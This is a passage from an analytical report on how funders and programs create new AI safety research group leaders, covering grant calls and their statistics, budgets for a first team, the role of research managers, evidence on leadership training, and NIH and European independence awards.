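Researchers who cannot find a host on these terms can try to bring their own funding by applying to an open grant call. The largest calls pay far more than Catalyze's circle of donors, but established professors also apply to them, usually with longer publication lists, a finance office and students who are ready to start. A funder can therefore spend millions on good research without producing any new research leads.

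### How a call works

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one of the largest calls, the Alignment Project, which took applications from July 30 to September 10, 2025. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first sent an expression of interest with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. They also listed five relevant papers or other outputs.

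Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert whom the institute assigned to them. A panel that excluded the sponsors judged whether each full application was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver the project. The institute planned to announce its decisions in November and wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing.

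UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so about one applicant in eight got four weeks of help from a sponsor, and at most 7.5 percent received funding. A first-time lead would probably learn more from that help than a professor who has already written many proposals. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

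Other funders made the first step shorter. Open Philanthropy initially asked for only 300 words in its 2025 call on technical AI safety, and the organizers of Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 call, wrote in their launch announcement that an application should take one or two hours. An unknown applicant can fill out a short form with little effort, but evaluators don't learn much from it and may rely more on reputation as a result.

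### Rules that decide who can lead

A funder that chooses research topics can take over part of a research lead's job. When UK AISI launched its call, it said it had deliberately listed research areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Such a list helps a mathematician or an economist who is new to the field find a worthwhile question, but the funder has already made part of the choice. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* advised newcomers to start with the funder's reasons for selecting its research directions, which prepares them to choose a question better than a list of projects would. UK AISI also accepted good ideas outside its priorities, and a funder that wants new agendas should do the same.

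Eligibility rules matter at least as much. In the Alignment Project, the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organization for the whole grant, so most doctoral students could join a project but not lead one. Independent researchers could apply, and UK AISI expected to pair them with an organization that would receive and manage the money. But the grant agreement is with the host and ends if the lead moves to another university. A lead could choose the research questions and supervise two people without really controlling the resources. A clause letting the lead take the remaining money to a new host would help.

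UK AISI's grant rules protect public money, but they also favor people who already run a group. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on milestones. A university can cover salaries in the meantime, but a new non-profit may be unable to make its first payroll. The institute may consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. It does not pay for training because it expects teams to have the skills they need, so a first-time lead cannot use the grant to learn how to manage people.

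Computing support puts newcomers and professors on more equal terms, since both can use cloud credits, but credits don't pay salaries. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered graduate students a one-year fellowship with a $75,000 stipend and $75,000 for computing and research costs. That is generous for one person but leaves little for hiring another.

A grant can only seed a lasting group if more money follows. Timaeus, for example, started with $142,000. In the second half of 2023 it was due to receive another $29,400 through Lightspeed and $426,000 through a parallel round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records a further $1,557,000 in January 2025.

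Other new groups cannot count on a second round. When UK AISI announced its 60 awards, it said applications would open again in the summer, but by August 2026 UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar program that year as unlikely. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team a few months after launching the grants named after the team. In a February 25, 2026 update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call. Applications had closed 18 days earlier, and Coefficient Giving expected to fund fewer projects than planned.

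### The main calls from 2023 to 2026

Funders have become more ambitious since 2023. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on its 2025 call. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that it had funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* and *Grants* describe its earlier, smaller awards. Leading AI companies and philanthropic partners set up a joint fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supported 27 projects and then invited larger proposals in 2026, according to its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. Coefficient Giving also sought governance work, including research and training programs, in *Request for Proposals: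 AI Governance*.

A dash means that the announcement gives no figure.

| Call | Date | Budget | Applications | Awards | Size of award | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants | Mid-2023 | $9.62 million recommended | Over 200 | 95 | $1,000 to $493,000; median $54,900 | Survival and Flourishing Fund; Nnadi for applications |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million | – | – | $100,000 to $2 million | OpenAI |
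| AI Safety Fund | From late 2023 | Over $10 million | Over 100 for one group of awards | – | – | Frontier Model Forum |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 2024 | – | – | 20 | Up to £200,000 | UK AISI |
| AI Safety Science | February 2025 | Over $10 million awarded | – | 27 | About $370,000 on average | Schmidt Sciences |
| Technical AI safety | 2025 | About $40 million | – | – | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | – | – | – | £50,000 to £200,000 | UK AISI |
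| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | Over 800 | 60 | £50,000 to £1 million; about £450,000 on average | UK AISI |
| AI governance | Deadline January 2026 | – | – | – | – | *Request for Proposals: AI Governance* |
| Forecasting and reasoning | Closed February 2026 | – | – | – | – | Coefficient Giving |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Deadline May 2026 | – | – | – | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* |

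Lightspeed received more than 200 applications. That figure is a minimum because it counts only the people who ticked one particular option on the form. It comes from an email that the organizers sent to that group, which Nnadi, an applicant, quoted.

### Who received Lightspeed's money

Lightspeed Grants, whose largest funder was the investor Jaan Tallinn, is a good test case because the Survival and Flourishing Fund published every recipient and amount. The classification below is based mainly on each entry's name. An entry counts as AI safety research if its title names a technical safety topic or its organization mainly does such research. Organizations that started in 2023 count as new. An entry under one person's name counts as solo if it is below $150,000 and as a possible first-time lead if it is above that, since a larger sum might pay for a second person.

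| Recipient | Entries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Established groups | 6 | $1.16 million |
| New organizations | 5 | $1.53 million |
| Possible first-time leads | 3 | $0.70 million |
| Solo researchers | 17 | $0.86 million |
| Unclear | 8 | $0.91 million |
| Other work, such as campaigns, events, training and biosecurity | 56 | $4.46 million |

The five new organizations are Apollo Research, Timaeus, Orthogonal, Palisade Research and Siméon Campos's SaferAI. They received about 30 percent of the research money. Apollo had already launched, so Lightspeed did not create all of them. The call seems to have done more to help young organizations through their first year than to start them.

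Half of the solo researchers received about $50,000 or less. At the rate MATS pays during an extension, $50,000 supports one person for six and a half months, with nothing left to hire a colleague. Still, two of the solo recipients appear to be Adam Shai, who founded Simplex, and Jacques Thibodeau, who co-founded Coordinal. A funder that counted research leads on the day of the awards would have missed both, although their later careers do not show that the grant led them to start these organizations.

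Several classifications are doubtful. The three possible first-time leads (Carey, Payor and Wang) may have worked alone for longer than the others. FAR.AI, counted here as established, was about a year old. One solo entry, for a review of alignment methods, may belong to a professor with a laboratory. The unclear entries include "Freestyle Research" and a project on shard theory that could have had one member or several. If all eight unclear entries were new groups, the number of new organizations would rise from 5 to 13, so the table supports only rough comparisons.

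The best-publicized awards from the Alignment Project went to established people. UK AISI highlighted economists at Yale and MIT, two Stanford scientists, and LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in AI. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names three more professors. LawZero is new but has a very experienced leader, so counting new organizations can overstate the number of new leads. Universities and funders tend to publicize famous recipients, so these may not represent all 60.

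Grants to existing laboratories can still help ease the shortage of supervision. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen reports that a two-year award to three of its principal investigators will fund five researchers to work full-time on the project. Some of the five may later lead their own groups. A funder that wants this outcome could ask the investigators how much freedom each researcher will have in the second year.

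### What a first group costs

Suppose a researcher who has never led anyone wants to hire two people for 18 months. In the lower budget below, the lead earns $155,000 a year, the bottom of the MATS Residency's range. Each researcher gets $7,680 a month, which MATS offers during an extension, and $8,000 a month for compute, also the MATS amount. In the higher budget, the lead earns $220,000 a year and the researchers earn $155,000 each, with $15,000 a month for compute, the amount company fellowships offer.

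| Cost over 18 months | Lower budget | Higher budget |
|---|---|---|
| Lead's pay | $232,500 | $330,000 |
| Two researchers' pay | $276,480 | $465,000 |
| Computing for the two researchers | $288,000 | $540,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits, assumed to be 20% of pay | $101,796 | $159,000 |
| Office, travel and administration, assumed to be 10% of the above | $89,878 | $149,400 |
| Total | $988,654 | $1,643,400 |

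The 20 and 10 percent figures are guesses, and real costs vary a lot between countries. A theoretical group could drop most of the computing and save over a quarter of the lower budget. Even so, few of the awards in the earlier table would cover a group like this. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, and UK AISI records the same gift as £5.6 million, which implies an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the largest normal award, £1 million, would pay for the lower budget but not the higher one. On the lower budget, the average award would last about 11 months and the Challenge Fund's maximum about five months.

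A grant buys more research from a professor than from someone starting a new group, because the university already pays the professor's salary and provides an office. An evaluator who compares proposals by output per pound will therefore tend to choose the professor, even if the call is meant to create new groups. Academic funders often avoid this by running separate awards for new group leaders.

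### What a 12-month grant does to hiring

A first-time lead usually cannot advertise a job until the funding is confirmed. If hiring then takes three months, a 12-month grant leaves nine months of work to offer. Many good candidates will refuse to leave a permanent job or move abroad for a nine-month position. The lead may end up hiring nobody, or a friend who is available.

The lead also has to apply for the next grant early. On UK AISI's timetable, it took about four months to go from opening the call to signing an agreement. A lead with a 12-month grant would need to apply again after eight months, when the team had worked together for only five. With a 24-month grant and the same delays, the lead could offer 21-month contracts and would have 17 months of the team's work to show before applying again. The longer grant costs more, but a funder could reduce its risk by reviewing the project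 halfway.

At a webinar in August 2025, an applicant to the Alignment Project pointed out that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit researchers. UK AISI answered that applicants could build recruitment time into the project and delay the start if necessary. It would be simpler for a funder to pay the lead from the first day and count the project's duration from when the first employee arrives.

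### Open calls and hand-picked researchers

Some funders prefer to find promising people and back them directly. An open call reaches people the funder would not have thought to contact. OpenAI wanted applicants who had never worked on alignment, and UK AISI received applications from 466 institutions, more than any program officer could have searched personally. Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as "partly an experiment" to find out how much demand there was for funding, which it could hardly have learned from people it already knew.

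However, someone has to read all the applications, and their number can grow quickly. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 report, the fund averaged 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023. FAR.AI, which received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to award as grants, considered only researchers whom trusted experts had nominated. FAR.AI explained in *Grantmaking* that it had limited capacity to evaluate applications but planned to open public calls soon. Nominations save time, but they favor people who already know an expert, and those people are likely to find funding anyway.

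Open calls also miss capable researchers with secure jobs who may not consider leading a group until someone suggests it. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team also approaches people directly, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Its "active grantmaking" includes pitching neglected projects to potential grantees and supporting people who found organizations. The team evidently sees this as a complement to its "passive grantmaking", which covers unsolicited proposals and open calls.

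The Survival and Flourishing Fund took open applications in 2023 but let its evaluators act on strong individual opinions. Its process favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable, whereas UK AISI required applications to pass all five of its criteria. The fund's approach probably gives an unusual first-time lead a better chance but leads to more failures. The fund also awarded Apollo Research $490,000 before the round had finished, and Tallinn gave $1 million directly to a group at MIT.

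There is little evidence on which approach produces more leads. Open Philanthropy reviewed an early AI safety call about a year and a half after the projects began. It had contributed $1,186,000, mainly to help the field grow, and found it "somewhat difficult" to assess how well that had worked. A funder could make the next review easier by asking every applicant, including those it rejects, how many people they supervise when they apply and again three years later.

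Until there are better data, the most promising option seems to be finding people through an open call and then backing the best of them individually. The funder could give 20 unknown applicants enough money for six months' work, then offer the strongest few two years of funding, a host and help with hiring. It would have to tell all 20 at the start what it will be looking for, so that they don't have to guess.

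## Teaching and supporting people who lead a team for the first time

A researcher who wins funding for a group may have to recruit and manage people within months. Andrew Draganov was taking part in LASR Labs, a London research program, when he helped the organization Arcadia Impact apply to the Alignment Project. After UK AISI approved the funding, he became research lead of a new team and had to hire seven researchers at once. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how they did this.

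They paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, then graded the proposals without seeing the names. Draganov thinks he could have judged research ability about as well from the proposals and references alone. The interviews mostly showed who would fit in. He wrote this four months into the project, too early to know whether he had chosen well. A lead who spends 20 minutes on each proposal would need nearly 17 hours to grade 50.

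### What changes for the lead

New leads have to choose projects that suit someone else's skills and judge results they did not produce. They may have to tell a colleague that three months of work should stop. They also become responsible for other people's salaries. A program can teach parts of this job, and other staff can take over some of the rest.

| Task | What a program can teach | What someone else can take over | What stays with the lead |
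|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing projects | How to scope a project and define failure in advance | Turning the idea into a dated plan | Deciding which question deserves a colleague's year |
| Reviewing work | How to look for errors before a paper is written up | Comments on early drafts | Judging whether the evidence supports the claim |
| Hiring | How to design and grade a work test | Advertising, scheduling and collecting references | Choosing the person |
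| Giving criticism | Practice on real cases with other new leads | Noticing that someone is stuck or unhappy | Telling them that the work falls short |
| Stopping projects | How to set review dates and stopping rules | Reminding the lead when a date arrives | Making the decision and explaining it |
| Raising money | How to write a proposal and a budget | Tracking spending and drafting reports | Making the case for the research |

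Universities divide the work in much the same way. In the arrangement presented at a 2024 conference session of SRAI, an association of research administrators, the principal investigator selects the team and assigns its tasks, while a project manager coordinates proposals and helps with budgets. Wake Forest University lets principal investigators delegate some duties but holds them responsible for following the rules and keeping the workplace free of harassment.

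New leads can also supervise too closely. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders* describes a technical manager who had each team member write down their intended outcomes every morning, report back every evening, and make slides for their weekly meeting with the manager. The team was unhappy with this, and an anxious first-time lead could easily do something similar.

### What a research manager does

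Cameron Holmes spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance before joining MATS as a research manager in London. In *About my Job*, Holmes describes meeting each fellow for about 30 minutes a week. They discuss progress and well-being, plan experiments, set goals for the next week and prepare questions for the mentor. Holmes spends about another hour per fellow on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts, helping with job or grant applications and sorting out practical problems.

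Research managers also help fellows prepare for milestones, including the research plan and the final symposium. They summarize progress for mentors and remove anything sensitive from the meeting notes. Holmes also tries to challenge fellows' plans, but finds this harder than offering support. A manager who offers plenty of help and little criticism early on can let a fellow spend weeks on uninformative experiments.

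Scientific supervision is the mentor's job. According to *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, MATS mentors and fellows by default meet for 30 minutes a week, half the minimum that MATS advertises, and talk only about research. The research manager helps with everything else, from conflicts with colleagues to poor sleep. This division is less strict during the extension, when Holmes had more room to comment on the research.

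A line manager assigns an employee's work, judges their performance and can usually influence their pay or dismissal. A fellowship's research manager generally has much less power over a fellow, who may therefore find it easier to admit that things are going badly with the mentor. But if a new lead hires a research manager directly, the manager reports to the lead and is poorly placed to mediate a researcher's complaint about the lead. A host organization could avoid this problem by employing one research manager for several small teams. UNC Lineberger, a university cancer center, has a similar pool of project managers, each of whom typically supports up to three researchers.

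Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, reports that fellows estimate, on average, that research management helps them get 18 percent more done. At that rate, a manager with six fellows would add about as much work as one extra fellow. Filan calls these numbers plausible but not obviously right. Fellows are guessing how they would have done without help, and those who like their manager may guess generously. The benefit may be larger when fellows get less scientific supervision, since the 2024 extension fellows found research managers more useful once their mentors stepped back.

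### Why research managers are hard to find

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* called research management a substantial bottleneck, after a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS. The job requires some knowledge of AI safety research, strong interpersonal skills and management experience. People with all three are rare, and those who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves.

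Kidd gave more detail that month in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He compared hiring a good people manager who also has research experience to trying to "hit two bullseyes". Safety teams were growing fast, and their managers already had many people to manage. He said 10 to 20 was usual at OpenAI, and he had heard of someone on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18. Such teams therefore look for researchers who can soon manage others.

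This is good evidence of one large employer's experience, and 80,000 Hours said other leaders had told it similar things. Neither said how many vacancies there were or how long they took to fill. Kidd also runs a program that hires research managers, so he benefits when more people apply.

Employers could ease the shortage by hiring more people from outside research. 80,000 Hours thinks that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job very well. Filan and his colleagues want more technical background, and write that research managers often have advanced degrees in fields such as computer science or physics. Holmes, who came from finance, found that a deep technical understanding of a fellow's work was not always necessary. Employers could hire some managers mainly for their skill with people and have mentors or other staff help them with technical questions.

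Pay may be part of the problem too. In 2026, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative advertised a salary of $100,000 to $145,000 for its *Research Manager, AI Safety* role. The MATS Residency starts at $155,000, so someone qualified for both would earn more by doing research. Pivotal Research, which runs a London fellowship, offered research managers £42,000 a year, pro rata, on contracts that ended in March 2025 unless extended, and few people would leave a secure management job for those terms.

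### Whether managing research leads to leading it

A post from May 2026, *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, argues for short contracts. It compares two ways for a researcher without a full-time job to spend three months: managing five research groups at a fellowship or joining one group as a fellow. The manager practices setting priorities, dividing work and keeping up morale, and sees five groups succeed or struggle, which would take a fellow more than a year. The manager also meets 15 to 20 fellows and five mentors, who may later provide references.

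The post's author, who had managed six groups, acknowledges that the post is one-sided and that its comparison partly caricatures the fellow's option. Research managers do not advance their own agenda and may lose momentum on existing projects. The author recommends the job mainly to people who already have a first-author publication.

The claim about management skills is convincing. Teichman's interviewees also valued evaluations from safety researchers they knew, so references from five mentors could help someone get hired. But those mentors would mostly have seen the person run meetings and keep projects on schedule. They could say less about how well the person chooses research questions, which is the first test of a research lead.

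The careers that former research managers describe give the claim little support. Holmes moved to another research management job at UK AISI. Another manager became chief of staff at MATS. Filan had already decided against a research career when he took the job, and *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* comes from someone who dislikes doing research. The May post's author returned to research through a PIBBSS fellowship but was considering a permanent move into management. The strongest support comes from Henry Sleight, who says in *Hiring* (2025) that working as a research program manager helped him break into AI safety research, though he was still managing research programs at Constellation when he wrote this.

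These people chose the job for different reasons, so we can't tell from their careers how it would affect an ambitious researcher. Yams and colleagues observed in 2024 that good amplifiers seldom generate research ideas and often work as deputies to someone with stronger research taste. A three-month contract is probably a useful supplement for a researcher who has a question but has never managed anyone, though one who still needs a question would get better practice from another research project. MATS could test the claim by reporting how many of its former research managers now direct research.

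### Courses, peer groups and what they achieve

There seems to be little training specifically for new AI safety team leads, and no published evaluation of it. *There is now an EA managers Slack* announced a Slack group for managers at effective altruism organizations who had at least one paid direct report. Many of them were new to managing and had no experienced colleague to ask. The announcement gives no membership figures. In *Looking for ops lead peer mentoring*, the new head of operations at AFFINE, an AI safety organization, asked for a counterpart elsewhere to talk to every week, which suggests that such support is still hard to find.

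Some existing practices would be easy to copy. Holmes ran weekly sessions in which MATS's London research managers discussed difficult situations with the names removed. New leads from several small organizations could hold similar sessions together. People who have never managed anyone can practice part-time as mentors at Algoverse, a research program that trains its mentors, gives them a detailed guide and checks in with them weekly.

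Biologists have run much larger courses for two decades. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) launched its laboratory leadership training in 2005 for the young group leaders it supported. Samuel Krahl, who heads the training, said in a January 2023 interview published by JST, Japan's science and technology agency, that EMBO's training company holds about 24 open courses a year and another 20 to 30 at individual institutes. The open courses last three days for postdoctoral researchers and four for group leaders. He said that between 900 and 1,000 people take part in EMBO's training each year.

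Each leadership course has about 16 participants. They work on problems from their own laboratories, such as a conflict or a demotivated student, and the trainers avoid slides and standard case studies. Krahl says about half of the content comes from the participants. This format would suit new AI safety leads, because their problems are probably more like each other's than like those in a general management textbook.

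The Burroughs Wellcome Fund and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), two American funders of biomedical research, held courses in 2002 and 2005 and turned them into a handbook, *Making the Right Moves* (2006). The second edition added chapters on laboratory leadership and project management. A companion guide, *Training Scientists to Make the Right Moves*, explains how to plan, deliver and evaluate anything from a lunchtime seminar to a weeklong course. An AI safety program could build its own course from these materials.

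Leadership courses are widely used, but that does not show that they work. *Building leadership capacity among junior faculty* cites a survey in which 99 percent of responding North American academic health centers offered some leadership training, but says most such programs do not measure outcomes that would show whether they are effective.

Many participants enjoy the training. One of the 16 cancer researchers at a three-day workshop in June 2024 told The Cancer Researcher that it was "one of the best professional experiences of my life". Participants also tend to feel more capable afterwards. *Integration of leadership training for graduate and medical students* reports that the median score on a questionnaire in which students rated their confidence in their own leadership rose from 71 to 76.6 after a workshop. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.04) but modest.

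Such self-ratings can mislead. *Next Generation Leaders Programme* (Kingsley-Smith, Short and colleagues, 2022) evaluated an eight-month course for 26 biomedical researchers in Oxford. Most participants said they had become more resilient, but their scores on an established resilience questionnaire varied markedly. The COVID-19 pandemic, which coincided with the course, could have affected the scores, and there was no control group to help separate its effects from those of the course.

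*Combining a leadership course and multi-source feedback has no effect on leadership*, a Danish study with a control group, examined a course for people who ran specialist training for doctors. They attended two three-day residential modules and a follow-up day over six months, and wrote development plans for their own departments. The study combined the course with feedback from several kinds of colleagues and found no effect on participants' leadership skills. Much of the course covered teaching methods and training rules, so a course that concentrated on managing a small team might do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a longer course with homework will change how people lead.

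The best evidence of improved results comes from medical laboratories in Zambia. *Improving laboratory quality and capacity through leadership and management training* followed 31 managers and quality officers from 16 laboratories, who took a mentored course between 2016 and 2018 and each completed a practical project. All but two laboratories significantly raised their accreditation scores, and nine gained at least one star. The study had no comparison group of untrained laboratories, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the course. Research teams are also harder to assess than medical laboratories, which have a checklist for good work, because a research team can meet every deadline and still be studying the wrong question.

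Evidence that management training improves research is weaker still. *The lab management practices of “Research Exemplars” that foster research rigor* used interviews to identify habits of successful principal investigators, but less successful investigators may have the same habits. The study also called for more research and evidence-based training.

An AI safety program could produce better evidence on whether a course helps new leads by giving it to half of them and offering it to the other half six months later. Before the second group started, the program would ask researchers on both groups' teams whether they had received clear criticism and whether their lead had ended any weak projects. Any one program has few new leads, so several programs would have to combine their results to detect a moderate effect.

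### A new lead's week

The table shows how having a research manager for 16 hours might change the week of a lead who works 45 hours and has just hired three researchers. The 4.5 hours for progress checks are based on Holmes's figure of about 90 minutes per fellow. The other numbers are illustrative guesses.

| Task | Lead alone | Lead with a manager | Research manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own research | 6.5 | 18 | 0 |
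| Choosing and stopping projects | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Scientific meetings | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reviewing results, code and drafts | 9 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Progress checks and planning | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Criticism, conflicts and careers | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Hiring | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Fundraising and reports | 7 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Budgets, computing and logistics | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Lead and manager keeping each other informed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
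| Total hours | 45 | 45 | 16 |

The lead gains 11.5 hours a week for research, or could use some of them to supervise a fourth person. At the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's salaries, a manager working two days a week would cost $40,000 to $58,000 a year. The lead's extra hours are worth about $40,000 a year on a salary of $155,000 and $56,000 on one of $220,000, so the arrangement saves little or no money. It makes sense if the lead's research time is harder to replace than one would expect from the salary, as it often is when experienced researchers are scarce.

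A funder could add the position to a first grant. Over 18 months, this would add 6 to 9 percent, before benefits and overheads, to the previous section's lower budget for a three-person group. A smaller trial is also possible. Research teams at Iowa State can hire a project manager for as little as six hours a week or three months (Inside Iowa State, 2025). *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations* recommends that researcher-founders consider such help early, because otherwise they end up coordinating everything themselves. Its author does this kind of work and so may have an interest in recommending it, but Arcadia's experience was similar. After four months, Draganov was still both research lead and program manager, and Arcadia was advertising for a senior generalist to help run the team.

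The manager does not reduce the four hours that the lead spends choosing and stopping projects. If one of the three researchers has reached a dead end, the manager may notice the missed milestones first and put the project on the agenda. The lead still has to decide whether to give the project another month or end it, and then tell the researcher.

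## What academic independence awards show

Universities have been trying to create new group leaders for much longer than AI safety programs have. After finishing a doctorate, a biologist typically spends about five years as a postdoctoral researcher (a postdoc) in someone else's laboratory before starting their own. By the mid-2000s, PhD holders were 42 on average when they won their first R01, the standard grant for independent projects from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to *Fellowships, Grants, & Awards*. NIH and other funders responded with awards that let researchers run a laboratory sooner or with less risk.

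### Awards that skip the postdoc

NIH launched its Director's Early Independence Award in 2011 for people who have just finished a doctorate or clinical training. The call NIH (2026) published in June offers up to $350,000 a year, plus the host institution's overheads, for up to five years. NIH expects to make about ten awards. For 2025, it planned 12 or 13 awards of up to $250,000 a year, according to UW–Madison's *NIH Director’s Early Independence Awards (DP5) 2025*.

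NIH's definition of a researcher who is not yet independent would be useful well beyond medicine. Applicants must still need a mentor's approval for their research direction, rely mainly on another investigator's funding, have no research space of their own, and be unable to apply for an R01 without a special exception. A host institution must give them an independent position by the time the project starts, though the position can be temporary and can depend on winning the award. The host must also explain how the researcher will get staff and, if they stay where they trained, how they will remain independent of their former mentors. Near the end of the first year, NIH visits to check that the researcher is independent, and it can cut the funding if the host has not provided enough support.

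The Whitehead Institute, a biomedical research center affiliated with MIT, has a smaller program with the same purpose. Its fellows skip the postdoc and receive space and resources to run their own laboratories (Whitehead Institute, 2025). An overview lists three fellows among 20 principal investigators (Whitehead Institute, 2022). The institute's *Select Past Fellows* lists nearly 40 people, including a dean of Harvard's medical school, the founding director of the Broad Institute and an astronaut. Most of the others are professors or run laboratories. The list is impressive, but the institute chose whom to include, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

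*Evaluation of the NIH Early Independence Award Initiative* (Tinkle, Han and colleagues, 2020) followed the 39 researchers who won the award from 2011 to 2013 and compared them with 117 early-career researchers who had won a first R01 of similar size and length in the same years. The award holders who answered the evaluation's survey had less than two years of research experience after their doctorate or clinical training, while the R01 holders had 3 to 12 years.

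| Outcome | Early Independence Award | First R01 | Group counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking mature enough to shape a research program | 88% | 87% | Survey respondents |
| Prepared to manage technical staff | 48% | 77% | Survey respondents |
| Later hired into a tenured position | 40% | 28% | Survey respondents |
| Later won another NIH research or career grant | 51% | 53% | All holders |
| Later won an R01 | 44% | 43% | All holders |

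Only the difference in readiness to manage staff was statistically significant. Other researchers also cited the award holders' papers more often. The holders evidently did not need several more years in someone else's laboratory to learn how to choose a question, but many felt unready to manage. One wrote that it took years to get enough mentoring to learn how to set up a group and supervise its members, "not to identify research questions". The current rules require the host to name mentors and say how often they will meet the holder. This may help, and so might a course for new laboratory heads.

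The survey covered only 25 award holders and 39 R01 holders, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. Even a gap of 29 percentage points in readiness to manage was only just statistically significant. The larger problem is that everyone in the comparison group had also won a major grant, so it excludes someone who spent eight years as a postdoc, never won an R01 and left research. The evaluation gives good evidence that carefully chosen people can skip the postdoc without obvious harm to their careers, but it can't show how many of them would have led a group without the award.

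Tinkle and colleagues first looked for a different comparison group. They found 17 people who had won similar awards from private foundations, but 14 of them also held the Early Independence Award. Because different funders had picked many of the same people, adding up the funders' successes would double count, as with Apollo Research and Simplex.

Five award holders complained that the award had ended their status as new investigators, which NIH uses to improve the chances of first-time applicants. One felt they had lost that status before gathering enough preliminary data for an R01. A funder that reserves money for newcomers should decide in advance whether a small first grant disqualifies them.

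### Awards that carry a postdoc into a faculty post

NIH's Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00) funds the end of a postdoc and the start of an independent faculty job. The K99 phase supports up to two more years under a mentor. The R00 phase then provides about $250,000 a year for up to three years, but only if the researcher has made satisfactory progress and an institution has hired them into an independent faculty post. A university therefore judges the researcher for itself before NIH pays for the laboratory, and the researcher can tell universities that they will bring funding.

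*Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees* (Woitowich, Hengel and colleagues, 2024) covers awards from 2006 to 2022, with an average of 234 new K99 awards a year at universities and other institutions outside NIH. In the paper's summary, about 89 percent of holders go on to the R00 phase, but in its results the figure is 78 percent overall and 81.8 percent as a yearly average. Recent awards probably explain much of the difference, because 426 of the 755 holders without an R00 had started in 2020 or later and could still be in the mentored phase. If NIH made about 234 awards in each of 2020 and 2021, roughly 3,000 people had started before 2020. The other 329 holders without an R00 are about 11 percent of that group, so nearly nine in ten of those who had enough time got a faculty post.

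Fewer then won a grant that would keep their laboratory going. *Guide to assembling a successful K99/R00 application*, written by long-standing NIH reviewers, states that most holders secure a grant equivalent to an R01 by the end of the R00 phase, but Woitowich and colleagues cite earlier work in which about half of R00 holders later won an R01. In their own data, the time from starting the R00 to winning a major NIH award ranged from 4.6 to 7.4 years, well beyond the three years of R00 funding. Winning one took longer for women, for people who stayed at the institution where they had been postdocs, and for those whose new employer was not among the 25 institutions with the most NIH funding.

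*Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* (Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues, 2024) compared award winners with unsuccessful applicants. It measured independence by whether people had applied to NIH, NCI's parent agency, for a research project grant as a principal investigator by 2022, because universities rarely let postdocs do so. Of those who won a K99/R00 between 2007 and 2017, 89.8 percent had applied. Among unsuccessful applicants, 55.9 percent of those whose proposals had been good enough for reviewers to discuss had applied, as had 47.7 percent of the rest. Winners and the better group of unsuccessful applicants both took a median of eight years from their doctorate to that first application, so the award did not achieve one of its main aims, which was to help researchers become independent sooner.

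### Awards that pay for a first group

European funders more often pay for a whole research group. The European Research Council's (ERC) Starting Grant has typically offered up to €1.5 million over five years to researchers two to seven years past their doctorate. Germany's Emmy Noether Programme supports a group for six years, and the Max Planck Society funds its research groups for five years or more. Recipients can hire doctoral students and postdocs from the start.

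Everyone who takes up one of these awards leads a group immediately, so the share of holders who "became group leaders" can't show how well the award works. A more useful measure is the share who still lead a group two or three years after the funding ends, compared with the same share among applicants who narrowly missed out.

| Award | Career stage | Length | What the holder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
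| Early Independence Award | Just finished a doctorate or clinical training | Up to 5 years | Up to $350,000 a year and a guaranteed position at the host |
| Whitehead Fellows | Instead of a postdoc | Not stated | Laboratory space and resources |
| K99/R00 | Postdoc with no more than 4 years' experience | Up to 2 years, then up to 3 | Support under a mentor, then about $250,000 a year in a faculty post |
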